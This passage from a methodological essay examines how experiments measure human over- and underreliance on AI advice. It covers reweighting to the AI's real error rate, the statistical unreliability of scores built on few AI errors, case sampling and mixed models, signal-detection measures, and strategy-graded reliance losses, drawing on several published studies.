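The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). Between first and final answers, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the group without explanations and rose by 2.5 points in the group with them, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce underreliance.

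They also take the RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the switch rates don't support this. Without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 28% of the time when it was wrong and 30% of the time when it was right. People kept most of their right answers because they seldom switched. With explanations, the rates were 31% when the AI was wrong and 39% when it was right, so people may have become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

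Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did more than increase deference, because greater deference would have lowered RSR significantly. But the estimated 2.4-point fall in RSR is uncertain enough that the true fall could be about 10 points, similar to the rise in RAIR.

### Reweighting to the AI's real accuracy

Reweighting estimates what the same behaviour would produce with a different mix of cases. The researcher measures how people do on each kind of case, then averages those results using each kind's share of the real work. For final accuracy in a two-option task, where a is the AI's accuracy and h is starting accuracy:

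final accuracy = a × [h + (1 − h) × RAIR] + (1 − a) × h × RSR

The two groups in the hotel experiment had slightly different starting accuracies, so the table below uses their average, 54.7%, for both. It assumes that starting accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, and that RAIR and RSR stay as they were in the experiment.

| AI accuracy | Verdict only | With explanations | Gain from explanations |
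|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as displayed | 53.7% | 55.1% | 1.4 points |
| 86%, as in reality | 64.1% | 67.5% | 3.4 points |

The gain more than doubles, although nobody behaves differently. Explanations helped people accept right advice, and right advice is more common in the second row. They may have led people to accept slightly more wrong advice, which is less common there. (The first row doesn't exactly match the observed accuracies because the groups started at different levels and the formula combines averages across participants.)

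The comparison between people and the AI changes even more. With explanations, people do 5 points better than the AI when it is right half the time, as in the experiment, but more than 18 points worse when it is right 86% of the time, its real accuracy. In the experiment, the AI was right in about 45% of disagreements, so people lost little by keeping their own answers. At its real accuracy, it would be right in about 84% of them. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with AI advice do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Their participants didn't meet this standard because they were not significantly more accurate than people alone. To meet it at the AI's real accuracy, they would also have to be right more than 86% of the time.

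Oversampling the AI's errors can reverse the apparent value of an intervention. In the hotel task, an interface that made people switch 9 percentage points more often, whether the AI was right or wrong, would lower final accuracy by 0.4 points with the balanced sample but raise it by 2.8 points at the AI's real accuracy. A warning that made people switch less often would therefore seem slightly useful in the experiment but reduce accuracy in practice.

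Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles give a real example of an unstable ranking. The AI gave six right and four wrong answers, and students who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for those who saw written explanations. But the explanation group accepted more of the AI's right answers (84% against 76%), so if students behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, that group would do better once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. On a standard test set, the model that supplied the probabilities was right 87.9% of the time. The differences between the groups were not significant, so neither ranking is secure.

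Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations answered 72.5% of the law school questions correctly, which Cohen and colleagues point out is better than the AI's own 60%. The students accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, they would beat the AI only if its accuracy were below about 81%. So people can improve on an AI that makes many errors, but whether they would improve on ChatGPT-5 in ordinary use depends on its accuracy on an ordinary set of such questions.

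### Reweighting by difficulty

Changing the AI's accuracy in the formula leaves the overreliance rate alone, but that rate needs reweighting if the errors in the experiment are easier or harder than real ones. In the earlier example with 100 cases, it was 24% when the AI erred on easy cases and 56% when it erred on hard ones. If a researcher shows equal numbers of each, the average is 40%. If nine in ten of the AI's real errors are on hard cases, the rate should be:

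0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 56% = 53%

The underreliance rate needs its own weights, based on how many easy and hard cases the AI gets right. The rate was 3.5% on easy cases and 31.5% on hard ones, which averages to 17.5% if the AI is right on equal numbers of each. Suppose instead that there are 50 easy and 50 hard cases, and the AI makes 20 errors, 18 of them on hard cases. The AI is then right on 48 easy cases and 32 hard ones, and the underreliance rate falls to about 15%.

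To find the weights, researchers can run the model on a large, ordinary set of cases and measure how well people do on a sample of them without AI. This takes less work than repeating the whole experiment. The weights can also reflect things other than difficulty, such as the type of error. In the hotel experiment, half of the AI's errors were fake reviews it had called genuine and half were genuine reviews it had called fake, but a real classifier may make one of these errors more often than the other.

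Reweighting can't supply results for cases that the experiment left out. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people had AI help only on questions where the model's confidence was low. The help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong. Applying those figures to all the paper's questions, of which the model got 68.9% right, would give a gain of about 14 points instead of the 10 observed. But the model's right answers to high-confidence questions could look quite different, and people may have needed less help with those questions.

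### Would people behave the same way?

All these calculations assume that people would treat each case the same way under the real mix. This assumption can fail because, as described earlier, people may defer more to an AI that is usually right.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, participants learned after each question whether the AI had been right and then rated their trust in it. When doctors first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high at that point and 8% if it was lower. Doctors rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust was moderately correlated (about 0.43) with a running score of the AI's recent successes. More trusting doctors may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that when people receive feedback, adding errors to a sample changes how they treat the remaining advice.

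The assumption is safer for the hotel experiment, where participants got no feedback and so could judge the AI mainly by how often it agreed with them. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, they would disagree with it on 50% of reviews in the balanced sample and on about 47% at its real accuracy, a difference few people would notice.

The 3.4-point gain is less reliable as a forecast for a website that uses the tool every day, because it assumes that people would behave as they did in the experiment when given a different mix of cases. Staff there might discover that the AI is right 86% of the time and simply copy it. They would then also be right 86% of the time, and the explanations would add nothing.

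### When are chosen errors worth using?

Researchers have the strongest reason to choose the AI's errors when they want to compare two interfaces. Both groups can see the same cases with the same errors, and including more errors makes the comparison more precise. Choosing errors also lets researchers study rare but serious failures without waiting for them to happen. A natural sample may be realistic, but if most participants see one error or none, it provides little evidence about how people respond to errors.

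The drawback of choosing or inventing the AI's errors is that readers can easily mistake the results for estimates of what happens in practice. Final accuracy depends directly on the displayed accuracy, which the researcher picked, and the overreliance rate depends on where the researcher put the errors. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", a lower grade than a demonstrated effect, partly because such experiments don't establish how large an effect is in clinical work.

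Oversampling real errors is usually the better compromise. Researchers know how much they oversampled, so they can reweight the results to match the AI's actual error rate, and the wrong answers come with the model's own explanations. Results from invented errors can't be reweighted this way unless researchers can say which real errors the invented ones resemble and how common those are. Invented errors are still better when researchers want to change the advice while keeping the case the same.

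Repeating a study with a real model can show whether a finding depends on the simulation. Srinivasan and Thomason had found that people made better decisions if the simulated AI gave reasons for its answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. They repeated the test on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. When people disagreed with the AI and their trust was low or high, their final accuracy was 67.8% with the adapted explanations and 58.4% without them. The benefit therefore didn't depend on randomly placed errors, though the researchers still chose challenging questions.

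## How much can a few AI errors per participant show?

Each participant usually sees only a few AI errors, whether or not researchers choose which errors to show. If the AI is right in 80% of 20 trials, it is wrong in 4, so a participant's overreliance rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Someone who would accept half of all wrong advice in the long run has a one in eight chance of scoring 0% or 100%.

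If a participant accepts 2 of the 4 wrong recommendations, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for proportions, runs from about 15% to 85%. For the invented participant from the start, who accepted 3 of 4, it runs from 30% to 95%. That participant's underreliance rate is more precise because it is based on 16 trials. They rejected correct advice on 2 of them, so the interval runs from 3.5% to 36%.

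Experiments of this size are common. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 experiments on people deciding with an algorithm's help. The medians were 89 participants and 28 decisions per person. If an AI with 80% accuracy advised on all 28, each person would see five or six errors.

### Participants without a score

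RSR is based on even fewer trials, because it counts only the AI errors on trials where the participant's initial answer was right. If the AI makes 2 errors and participants are initially right 70% of the time, 49% of participants have two such trials, 42% have one and 9% have none (0.3 × 0.3). The last group has no RSR, since it would be 0 divided by 0.

RAIR can be calculated only if the person's initial answer was wrong on at least one trial with correct advice, so it is more often missing for strong participants, whereas RSR is more often missing for weak ones. For example, someone with a starting accuracy of 95% has a 44% chance of making no initial mistakes on 16 trials with correct advice, in which case RAIR can't be calculated.

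He and colleagues gave wrong advice on 2 of the 6 logic questions in each batch. The standard deviation of RSR was 43 to 48 percentage points in every group they reported. That is close to the maximum possible given the groups' averages, which means almost everyone scored either 0% or 100%.

Leaving out participants without a score biases the average if they differ from the rest. Suppose that half the participants start out right on 90% of the AI's errors and keep 90% of those answers when the AI disagrees. The other half start out right on 50% and keep 60%. The true average RSR is 75%, but researchers would get different results depending on how they calculate it:

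| Method | 2 errors per person | 20 errors per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual scores, leaving out people without one | 77% | 75% |
| Average individual scores, entering 50% for people without one | 74% | 75% |
| Average individual scores, entering 0% for people without one | 67% | 75% |
| Pool all trials | 79% | 79% |

With 2 errors, a quarter of the weak participants have no score, compared with 1% of the strong ones, so leaving out people without a score shifts the average towards the strong. Using more errors solves this problem but doesn't change the pooled figure, which gives more weight to people with more qualifying trials. The strong participants have almost twice as many. The pooled figure is the share of all contradicted right answers that people kept, while the average describes how the typical participant behaved. Either can be useful, but two studies can only be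 compared if they use the same one.

Schemmer and colleagues' original formulas pool trials across participants. Casolin and colleagues object with an example of two people who each make one mistake. One ignores the AI's right answer and the other accepts it, so the pooled RAIR is 1/2. If the second person had made two mistakes and accepted the right answer both times, the pooled RAIR would be 2/3, although the individual scores would still be 0% and 100%.

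Casolin and colleagues therefore average individual scores and enter 50% for anyone without one. In their experiment, the groups' average RSR was between 73% and 89%, so each 50% entered would usually lower a group's average. This probably had little effect, because each participant saw 5 AI errors. At a starting accuracy of 58%, only about 1% of people would be wrong on all 5 and so have no score. With 2 errors, about 18% would have no score, and the choice of method could determine the result.

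### Telling people apart

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people. Suppose the average overreliance rate is 50%, and people's true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On a single error trial, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, of which 0.15², or 0.0225, comes from real differences. The reliability of one trial is therefore 0.09. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses to relate a test's length to its precision, gives the reliability for k error trials:

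reliability = 0.09k ÷ [1 + 0.09(k − 1)]

| Error trials | Reliability | Total trials at 80% accuracy | Total trials at 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 10 | 67 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 20 | 133 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 50 | 333 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 100 | 667 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 200 | 1,333 |

Psychologists often want a reliability of at least 0.8 before they use a score to compare individuals, which here would take about 40 errors.

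With four AI errors per participant, overreliance scores would have a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation would be 25 points even if everyone had the same true rate of accepting wrong recommendations, so a wide spread of scores is poor evidence that people differ. Someone who accepts all four wrong recommendations probably has a true rate nearer 64% than 100%, because extreme scores are partly luck. If two people have true rates of 35% and 65%, their scores will rank them correctly 71% of the time and tie 19% of the time. The rest of the time, the more cautious person will seem more overreliant.

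Low reliability also weakens correlations between measured overreliance and traits such as trust in technology. Even if researchers measure the trait perfectly, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With 4 errors, a true correlation of 0.40 shrinks to about 0.21. Researchers would need about 170 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, instead of 47. A study of 60 people that finds no link between a trait and overreliance is therefore weak evidence that there is none. If such a study finds a significant link, it probably overestimates its size, because only large correlations reach significance in small samples.

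Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment shows how little 16 trials can reveal about individuals. Accuracy among the 240 participants had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, close to the 12 or so that chance alone would produce. Accordingly, the differences in accuracy between participants were practically zero in their statistical model. Participants may still have relied on the AI to different degrees, because someone who defers more gets more answers right when the AI is right and fewer when it is wrong, and these effects partly cancel out in final accuracy.

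Unreliable scores also change a lot when researchers measure the same people again. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who had underestimated their performance had an RSR of 72% before the tutorial and 30% after it, while those who had overestimated themselves went from 29% to 52%. The drift towards the average noted earlier for RAIR would bring the two groups' scores closer together but wouldn't reverse their order, so the tutorial may have had some effect, or the second batch may have added more noise.

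### The same few cases for everyone

A study can still estimate a group's average well from a few errors per person, because chance differences between people tend to cancel out. But if all participants see the same four errors, differences between those four cases and the AI's other errors don't cancel out, however many people take part. The variance of the group's average has three parts:

variance = σ²_people ÷ (number of people) + σ²_cases ÷ (number of different error cases) + σ²_rest ÷ (number of decisions)

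Here σ²_people is how much people's true rates vary, σ²_cases is how much acceptance varies from one AI error to another, and σ²_rest is everything else. Suppose that cases vary as much as people, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is close to the earlier example in which the overreliance rate was 24% on easy cases and 56% on hard ones. If the average rate is 50% and each person sees 4 errors, the standard errors are:

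| Participants | Different errors in the study | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 40 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | 2.5 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the uncertainty if they all see the same four errors. Drawing each person's four errors from a pool of 40 more than halves the uncertainty without adding participants or trials.

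With 1,000 people and 4 errors, researchers would calculate a margin of error of about 1.7 points if they ignored the chance variation in which cases were used. That margin applies to new participants who see the same four cases. Wolsiefer makes this point about psychological tests that use a fixed set of items. The margin for the AI's errors in general is at least 15 points.

Mishra and colleagues used a pool of 64 cars, 16 of which the AI had misjudged. For eight of these 16, the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical data agreed, and participants rejected the wrong advice 31.2% of the time. For the other eight, the assessments disagreed, and participants rejected the wrong advice 46.5% of the time. This comparison covers about 960 decisions, and if those were independent, the gap would be nearly five times its standard error. But it compares only eight cars with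 eight others, and when Mishra and colleagues analysed it by car, the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). They call the evidence weak.

Comparing two interfaces is easier, provided both groups see the same cases. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives variance formulas for many experimental designs. In this design, differences in case difficulty cancel out because they affect both groups equally. The remaining variance is the case-to-case variance in how much the interface helps, divided by the number of cases.

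This could matter in Casolin and colleagues' experiment, where everyone saw the same 12 bird photographs and the AI was wrong on 5. Average RSR was 89% without explanations and 73% with two kinds of explanation combined. With about 68 people in each group, the 16-point gap is more than three times the standard error due to participants. But if the effect of the explanations varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points, having only five photographs with AI errors would add a standard error of 9 points, and the gap could easily be due to the choice of photographs.

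The usual remedy is a mixed model, a regression that estimates variation between people and between cases at the same time. A simple version for AI-error trials is:

log-odds of accepting wrong advice = overall level + effect of interface + this person's deviation + this case's deviation

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) proposed mixed models for experiments in which people respond to a sample of words, faces or other stimuli, and showed that ignoring the variation among either participants or stimuli leads to substantial bias. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to AI explanations. Its 1,277 participants made 14,789 judgments on 678 texts, half of them AI-written. Its model includes a separate deviation for each participant and each text.

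Like Mishra and colleagues' model, a model with only these deviations still assumes that the interface has the same effect, in log-odds, on every case. If the effect varies between cases, researchers should add a term for that variation, as Judd and colleagues do in their model for this design. Otherwise they will overstate how confident they can be about new cases. A mixed model also cannot make up for a lack of cases, because with four errors it has only four points from which to estimate how much errors vary.

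Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disputes the advice to use as many stimuli as possible. Researchers choose their stimuli, so treating them as a random sample may be wrong, and an average can hide large differences between them. He reanalysed one experiment about whether it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret. Nearly half of its 20 scenarios didn't show the effect the average suggested. Simonsohn argues that five to ten carefully chosen stimuli are often enough to test whether an effect has the proposed cause, and that researchers should plot the result for each one.

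His recommendation suits an experiment on why people accept wrong advice. Plotting how often people accepted each AI error, next to people's unaided accuracy on the same case, would show whether one misleading case produced most of the overreliance. But an overreliance rate is an average over cases, so applying it to an AI's other errors requires enough cases, sampled to represent those errors.

### When the errors come

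When participants see only a few AI errors, the timing of those errors also matters. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to underrely on it later. But only 51 of the 274 experiments they reviewed examined whether the effect of the algorithm's help changed with repeated use or lasted after the help ended.

If 4 errors fall at random among 20 trials, 28% of participants see no error in the first five. This variation in timing adds to the differences between people's scores. Using the same order for everyone avoids that, but then researchers can't tell whether people accepted a late error because of the case itself or because it came late.

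Zhang, Tong and colleagues spread the errors out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, so researchers could track overreliance over time. The blocks, and the biographies within them, were randomly ordered. Under the earlier assumptions, ten errors give a reliability of about 0.50, compared with 0.28 for four.

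In three of the four groups, overreliance rose by about 1.5 points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. It fell slightly in the fourth group. People also agreed with the AI more often and spent less time on each biography as they went on. They may have grown tired or careless, or come to trust the AI. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do each block in a separate session, at least an hour apart, but this made no clear difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the task less tiring.

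In the analysis by block, people with separate sessions were significantly more overreliant, by about 11 points at the outset, but in the analysis with one score per participant, the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). The block analysis treated the ten blocks as independent, although the same dozen or so people in each group produced all ten results, so the per-participant analysis is the better guide to differences between groups. The rise over time is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the same people at different stages.

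### Rates of 0% and 100%

A rate of 0% or 100% also causes a problem for d' and c, the measures of discrimination and response bias, because its z-score is infinite. This happens often with only 4 AI errors, since a participant whose true rate of accepting wrong recommendations is 75% has a 32% chance of accepting all 4.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the log-linear correction, which adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of trials:

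corrected rate = (acceptances + 0.5) ÷ (trials + 1)

Suppose someone accepts the AI's answer in all 4 disagreements where it is right and in neither of the 2 where it is wrong. The corrected rates are 4.5/5, or 90%, and 0.5/3, or 17%, which give a d' of about 2.2. With four times as many trials and the same perfect record, d' would be about 3.5. Corrected scores from experiments of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

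The correction can also make people appear to discriminate when they do not. Suppose the advice is right on 16 trials and wrong on 4, and a person accepts all of it. The corrected acceptance rates are 97% and 90%, so d' is about 0.6, although this person makes no distinction between right and wrong advice. Someone who rejects everything gets a d' of about −0.6. This happens because adding the same amount changes a rate based on 4 trials more than one based on 16.

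Researchers can avoid this by making the additions proportional to the number of trials of each kind. For example, they could add 0.8 acceptances and 1.6 trials to the counts where the AI is right, and 0.2 acceptances and 0.4 trials to the counts where it is wrong. A person who accepts everything then has an acceptance rate of 95% in both cases and a d' of zero. But no correction supplies the missing information, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* advises estimating discrimination across several tasks.

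### When the model is rarely wrong

More accurate models make all of these problems worse, because they produce fewer natural errors. To show each person 20 errors from a model with 97% accuracy, researchers would need about 670 trials per person. Mishra and colleagues' participants took about 17 minutes for 16 trials, including the questionnaires. At about a minute per trial, 670 trials would take 11 hours. Zhang and colleagues saw overreliance increase over just 50 trials, which suggests that people might behave quite differently by the end of 670.

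To estimate a group average, researchers can spread the natural errors across many people. If 500 people each complete 20 trials with this model, they will see about 300 errors in total. About 54% of participants will see none, so researchers can learn little about individuals, but they can estimate the average overreliance rate if the 300 errors come from many different cases.

To compare individuals, researchers need many AI errors per participant, and in practice they have to add errors to get enough. As described earlier, adding errors can change how participants treat the AI's advice, especially if they learn which answers were wrong.

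A possible compromise is to start with a long series of tasks at the model's natural accuracy and put the extra errors at the end. Participants would then have realistic expectations when they saw the first extra error. But after noticing two or three errors close together, they might start to check more carefully, so their responses to later errors would no longer show how they normally treat the AI's advice.

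## Can a different score remove the distortion?

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the overreliance and underreliance rates. Each removes some of the influences described so far, but all still depend on which cases the AI gets wrong. The simple rates remain common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported an overreliance rate and 8 an underreliance rate, while 10 reported the replacement measure RAIR and 9 reported RSR.

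### Scores based on disagreements

As shown earlier, RAIR and RSR remove the arithmetic effect of starting accuracy but leave a selection effect, because which trials count depends on the person's own skill.

Both scores still depend on how willing people are to accept advice in general. Someone who never switches has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and someone who always switches has the reverse. Researchers can allow for this by adding the two scores and subtracting 100 points. The result is the gap between f_c and f_w, which is zero for both of these people.

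But the gap also changes with willingness to switch. In the earlier table of four AIs, the person had a constant d' of 1 and always used the best threshold, yet the gap fell from 38 points to 17 as the AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Both switch rates rose, but the rate for right advice was already closer to 100% and had less room to rise.

Five of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used another score, final accuracy on trials where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For the same person, this score rises from 69% to 81% with the better AI, mainly because that AI is right in more of the disagreements. The person therefore appears to have got better at using advice by this score and worse by the previous one, although their ability to recognise good advice did not change.

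### Signal detection scores

The signal detection scores use the same two switch rates as RAIR and RSR, so they also avoid the arithmetic effect of starting accuracy. Unlike the gap, d' stays at 1 for this person whichever AI they use, and only c changes.

Separating discernment from willingness in this way depends on an assumption called equal variance. The model treats the impressions that right and wrong advice make on a person as two bell curves of the same width. Suppose instead that right advice varies more, because some of it is obviously right and some looks odd. Its curve is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for wrong advice, and its average is one unit higher. A person who moves only their threshold would then get these scores:

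| Threshold | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| Medium | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Lenient | 91% | 84% | 0.33 |

The person seems to lose two-thirds of their discernment, even though only their leniency has changed. Since people may become more lenient with a better AI, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the better AI made them less discerning.

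A single pair of switch rates can't reveal this problem, because the model converts two rates into two scores and so always fits perfectly. Berger and colleagues assumed equal variance, and in 37 of 41 comparisons their model correctly predicted whether people with advice would be more accurate than the procedure in which a second person settles disagreements. That result doesn't test the equal-variance assumption, because the prediction follows from the acceptance rates, and d' and c are just those rates in another form.

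A proper test needs graded answers. Participants could rate each disagreement on a scale from "certain that I am right" to "certain that the AI is right". Researchers would then calculate the two acceptance rates as if the threshold lay at each point on the scale, convert them to z-scores, and plot the rate for right advice against the rate for wrong advice. If the bell curves are equally wide, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which applies this method to language models' confidence in their own answers, gives a score that allows for a different slope, s:

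d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (height at which the line crosses the vertical axis)

In the example, the slope and the height are both 0.67, so d_a is 0.78 at every threshold. But estimating a slope takes many more AI errors than the four or five that participants usually see.

The curves may also have the wrong shape. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) warns that when evidence has three peaks, signal detection theory can't represent it and will misestimate people's thresholds. An AI that makes some absurd errors and some very convincing ones could produce this pattern.

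Averaging acceptance rates across people before calculating d' can cause a further error. Two people can both have a d' of about 2 even if one is lenient, accepting 98% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and the other is strict, accepting 50% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of only 1.3. Berger and colleagues averaged acceptance rates within each dataset before calculating d', so people may be somewhat better at recognising good advice than their results suggest.

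### Why d' still depends on the cases

Even if the assumptions hold for each kind of case, the d' for all cases together depends on the mix of easy and hard ones. In the earlier example, half of the 100 cases are easy and half are hard, and the AI makes 20 errors. People start out right on 95% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. Suppose that when they disagree with the AI about an easy case, they accept 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice, which gives a d' of 2. On hard cases they accept 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, which gives a d' of 0.5. Their response bias is zero on both kinds of case.

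| AI's errors | Overreliance rate | RAIR | RSR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on easy cases | 20% | 61% | 84% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Spread evenly | 44% | 62% | 75% | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| All on hard cases | 67% | 64% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.05 |

Moving the AI's errors cuts d' by more than half, even though people treat every case the same way. It also makes people look reluctant to accept advice in the top row and neutral in the bottom row. This happens because people rarely miss easy cases, so most of the right advice that contradicts them is about hard cases, whereas wrong advice can be about easy or hard cases, depending on where the AI errs.

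Researchers can fix this by using people's accuracy without AI to sort cases into easy and hard, then calculating d' separately for each group. In the example, they would get 2 and 0.5 whenever both scores can be calculated. But if the AI makes no errors on hard cases, they can't calculate d' for those cases, because d' depends on how often people accept wrong advice.

### Equal accuracy with a different bias

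In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) show what signal detection can add to a comparison of final accuracy. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some sets contained words that suggested a false theme. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had hypothesis-driven support, which let people explore the evidence but made no recommendation.

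Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups. The main difference was in response bias, measured by c. Compared with the group without AI, c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an added explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools. With hypothesis-driven support it was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. People who received a plain recommendation took 29 seconds per decision, compared with 48.5 seconds for those with hypothesis-driven support.

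These scores describe how people did the task, not how they used the advice. A "hit" here means finding a theme that is present, so a lower c means people were more willing to report a theme, whether or not the AI had suggested one. If the AI suggested themes more often than people would have reported them unaided, following it would lower a person's c.

The lower threshold that Benk and Miller describe as a hidden bias may have been an improvement. The group without AI was very cautious, with a c of about 1.16. If their d' was 1, they would have reported 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering c by 0.34 would change these figures to 37% and 9%, which would raise accuracy if real and false themes were equally common. Whether the change is good depends on how much worse a false report is than a missed theme.

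The plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven support differed by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference of 0.25 between a recommendation with an explanation and the hypothesis-driven support is more convincing. Each participant completed 10 training and 10 test trials, so a moderate difference in d' could have gone undetected.

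### Judging the strategy instead of the outcome

RAIR, RSR and the signal detection scores for advice all depend on whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects to it. Suppose a bank receives two loan applications with identical details, and its AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

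Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate if the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what was known beforehand. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI. That decision is still appropriate if the AI turns out to be wrong.

The verdict depends on what information the person could use. A person who knows only their own track record and the AI's does best by always following the more accurate of the two, and this can't produce a better result than that party working alone. People can do better if they know when the AI tends to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who use a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. People can also use the recommendation itself. If an AI rarely raises a false alarm but often misses problems,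 they can accept its alarms and check the cases it passes.

The objection to judging by outcome is strongest for loan repayment, criminal reoffending and other outcomes that nobody can predict with certainty. It is weaker for a maze, where anyone who traces the path can see that the AI chose the wrong exit. Even there, a person might reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

Whether reliance is judged by outcome or by strategy, a perfect score doesn't show how accurate someone's decisions are, as another of Fok and Weld's examples illustrates. Avery and Blake classify images correctly 80% and 50% of the time without help. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise when it is right. With its help they reach 82% and 55%. Both use the advice perfectly by either standard, but Avery is still much more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues say researchers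 often conflate reliance with the quality of decisions.

### Measuring what reliance costs

Guo and colleagues turned the idea of judging the strategy into a set of measurements. They start with the reliance level, the share of initial disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They then compare the person's score, such as accuracy or money earned, with three others:

- The rational baseline is the better of two scores, one from always using the person's own answers and one from always using the AI's.
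- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the better one every time. This decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. A person with a higher level overrelies, and a person with a lower level underrelies.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. To calculate it, researchers rank the disagreements by the AI's advantage over the person and accept the AI's answer from the top of the list until they reach that level.

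The distance between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the score people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the score they lose by following it on the wrong cases. Because both are measured in score rather than in number of mistakes, a wrong choice between two almost equally good answers adds little to either.

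Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. They agree on 60 and are right on 54 of those. They disagree on 20 cases of an unfamiliar kind, where the AI is right on 16, and on 20 of a familiar kind, where the AI is right on only 6. The AI alone would get 76 right and the person alone 72, so the baseline is 76. An ideal decision-maker who can tell the two kinds apart, but knows nothing else about the cases, would follow the AI only on the unfamiliar ones and get 84 right, so the available gain is 8 cases.

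The table shows average results for this ideal decision-maker and three people who start with the same answers:

| | AI followed: unfamiliar, familiar | Reliance level | Cases right | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 20, 0 | 50% | 84 | 84 | 0% | 0% |
| Participant A | 18, 12 | 75% | 78 | 80 | 50% | 25% |
| Participant B | 12, 8 | 50% | 76 | 84 | 0% | 100% |
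| Participant C | 20, 20 | 100% | 76 | 76 | 100% | 0% |

Participant A follows the AI in 30 disagreements. Following the AI that often can give at most 80 right answers, if the participant follows it on all 20 unfamiliar cases and 10 familiar ones. Participant A gets 78, which is 6 fewer than the ideal decision-maker, and loses 4 of those 6 by following the AI too often and 2 by following it on the wrong cases. Participant B follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker but chooses the cases badly, and does no better than the AI alone.

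The simple overreliance rate is 75% for Participant A and 58% for Participant B, although A gets more cases right. Even the ideal decision-maker has a rate of 42%.

Discrimination loss measures how much performance people lose, at a given reliance level, by choosing poorly which advice to accept. It doesn't measure how well they can tell good advice from bad. Participant C copies the AI every time and has a discrimination loss of zero, because there is only one way to accept all the advice. Comparing the loss between people therefore makes sense only if their reliance levels are similar.

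### Three experiments reanalysed

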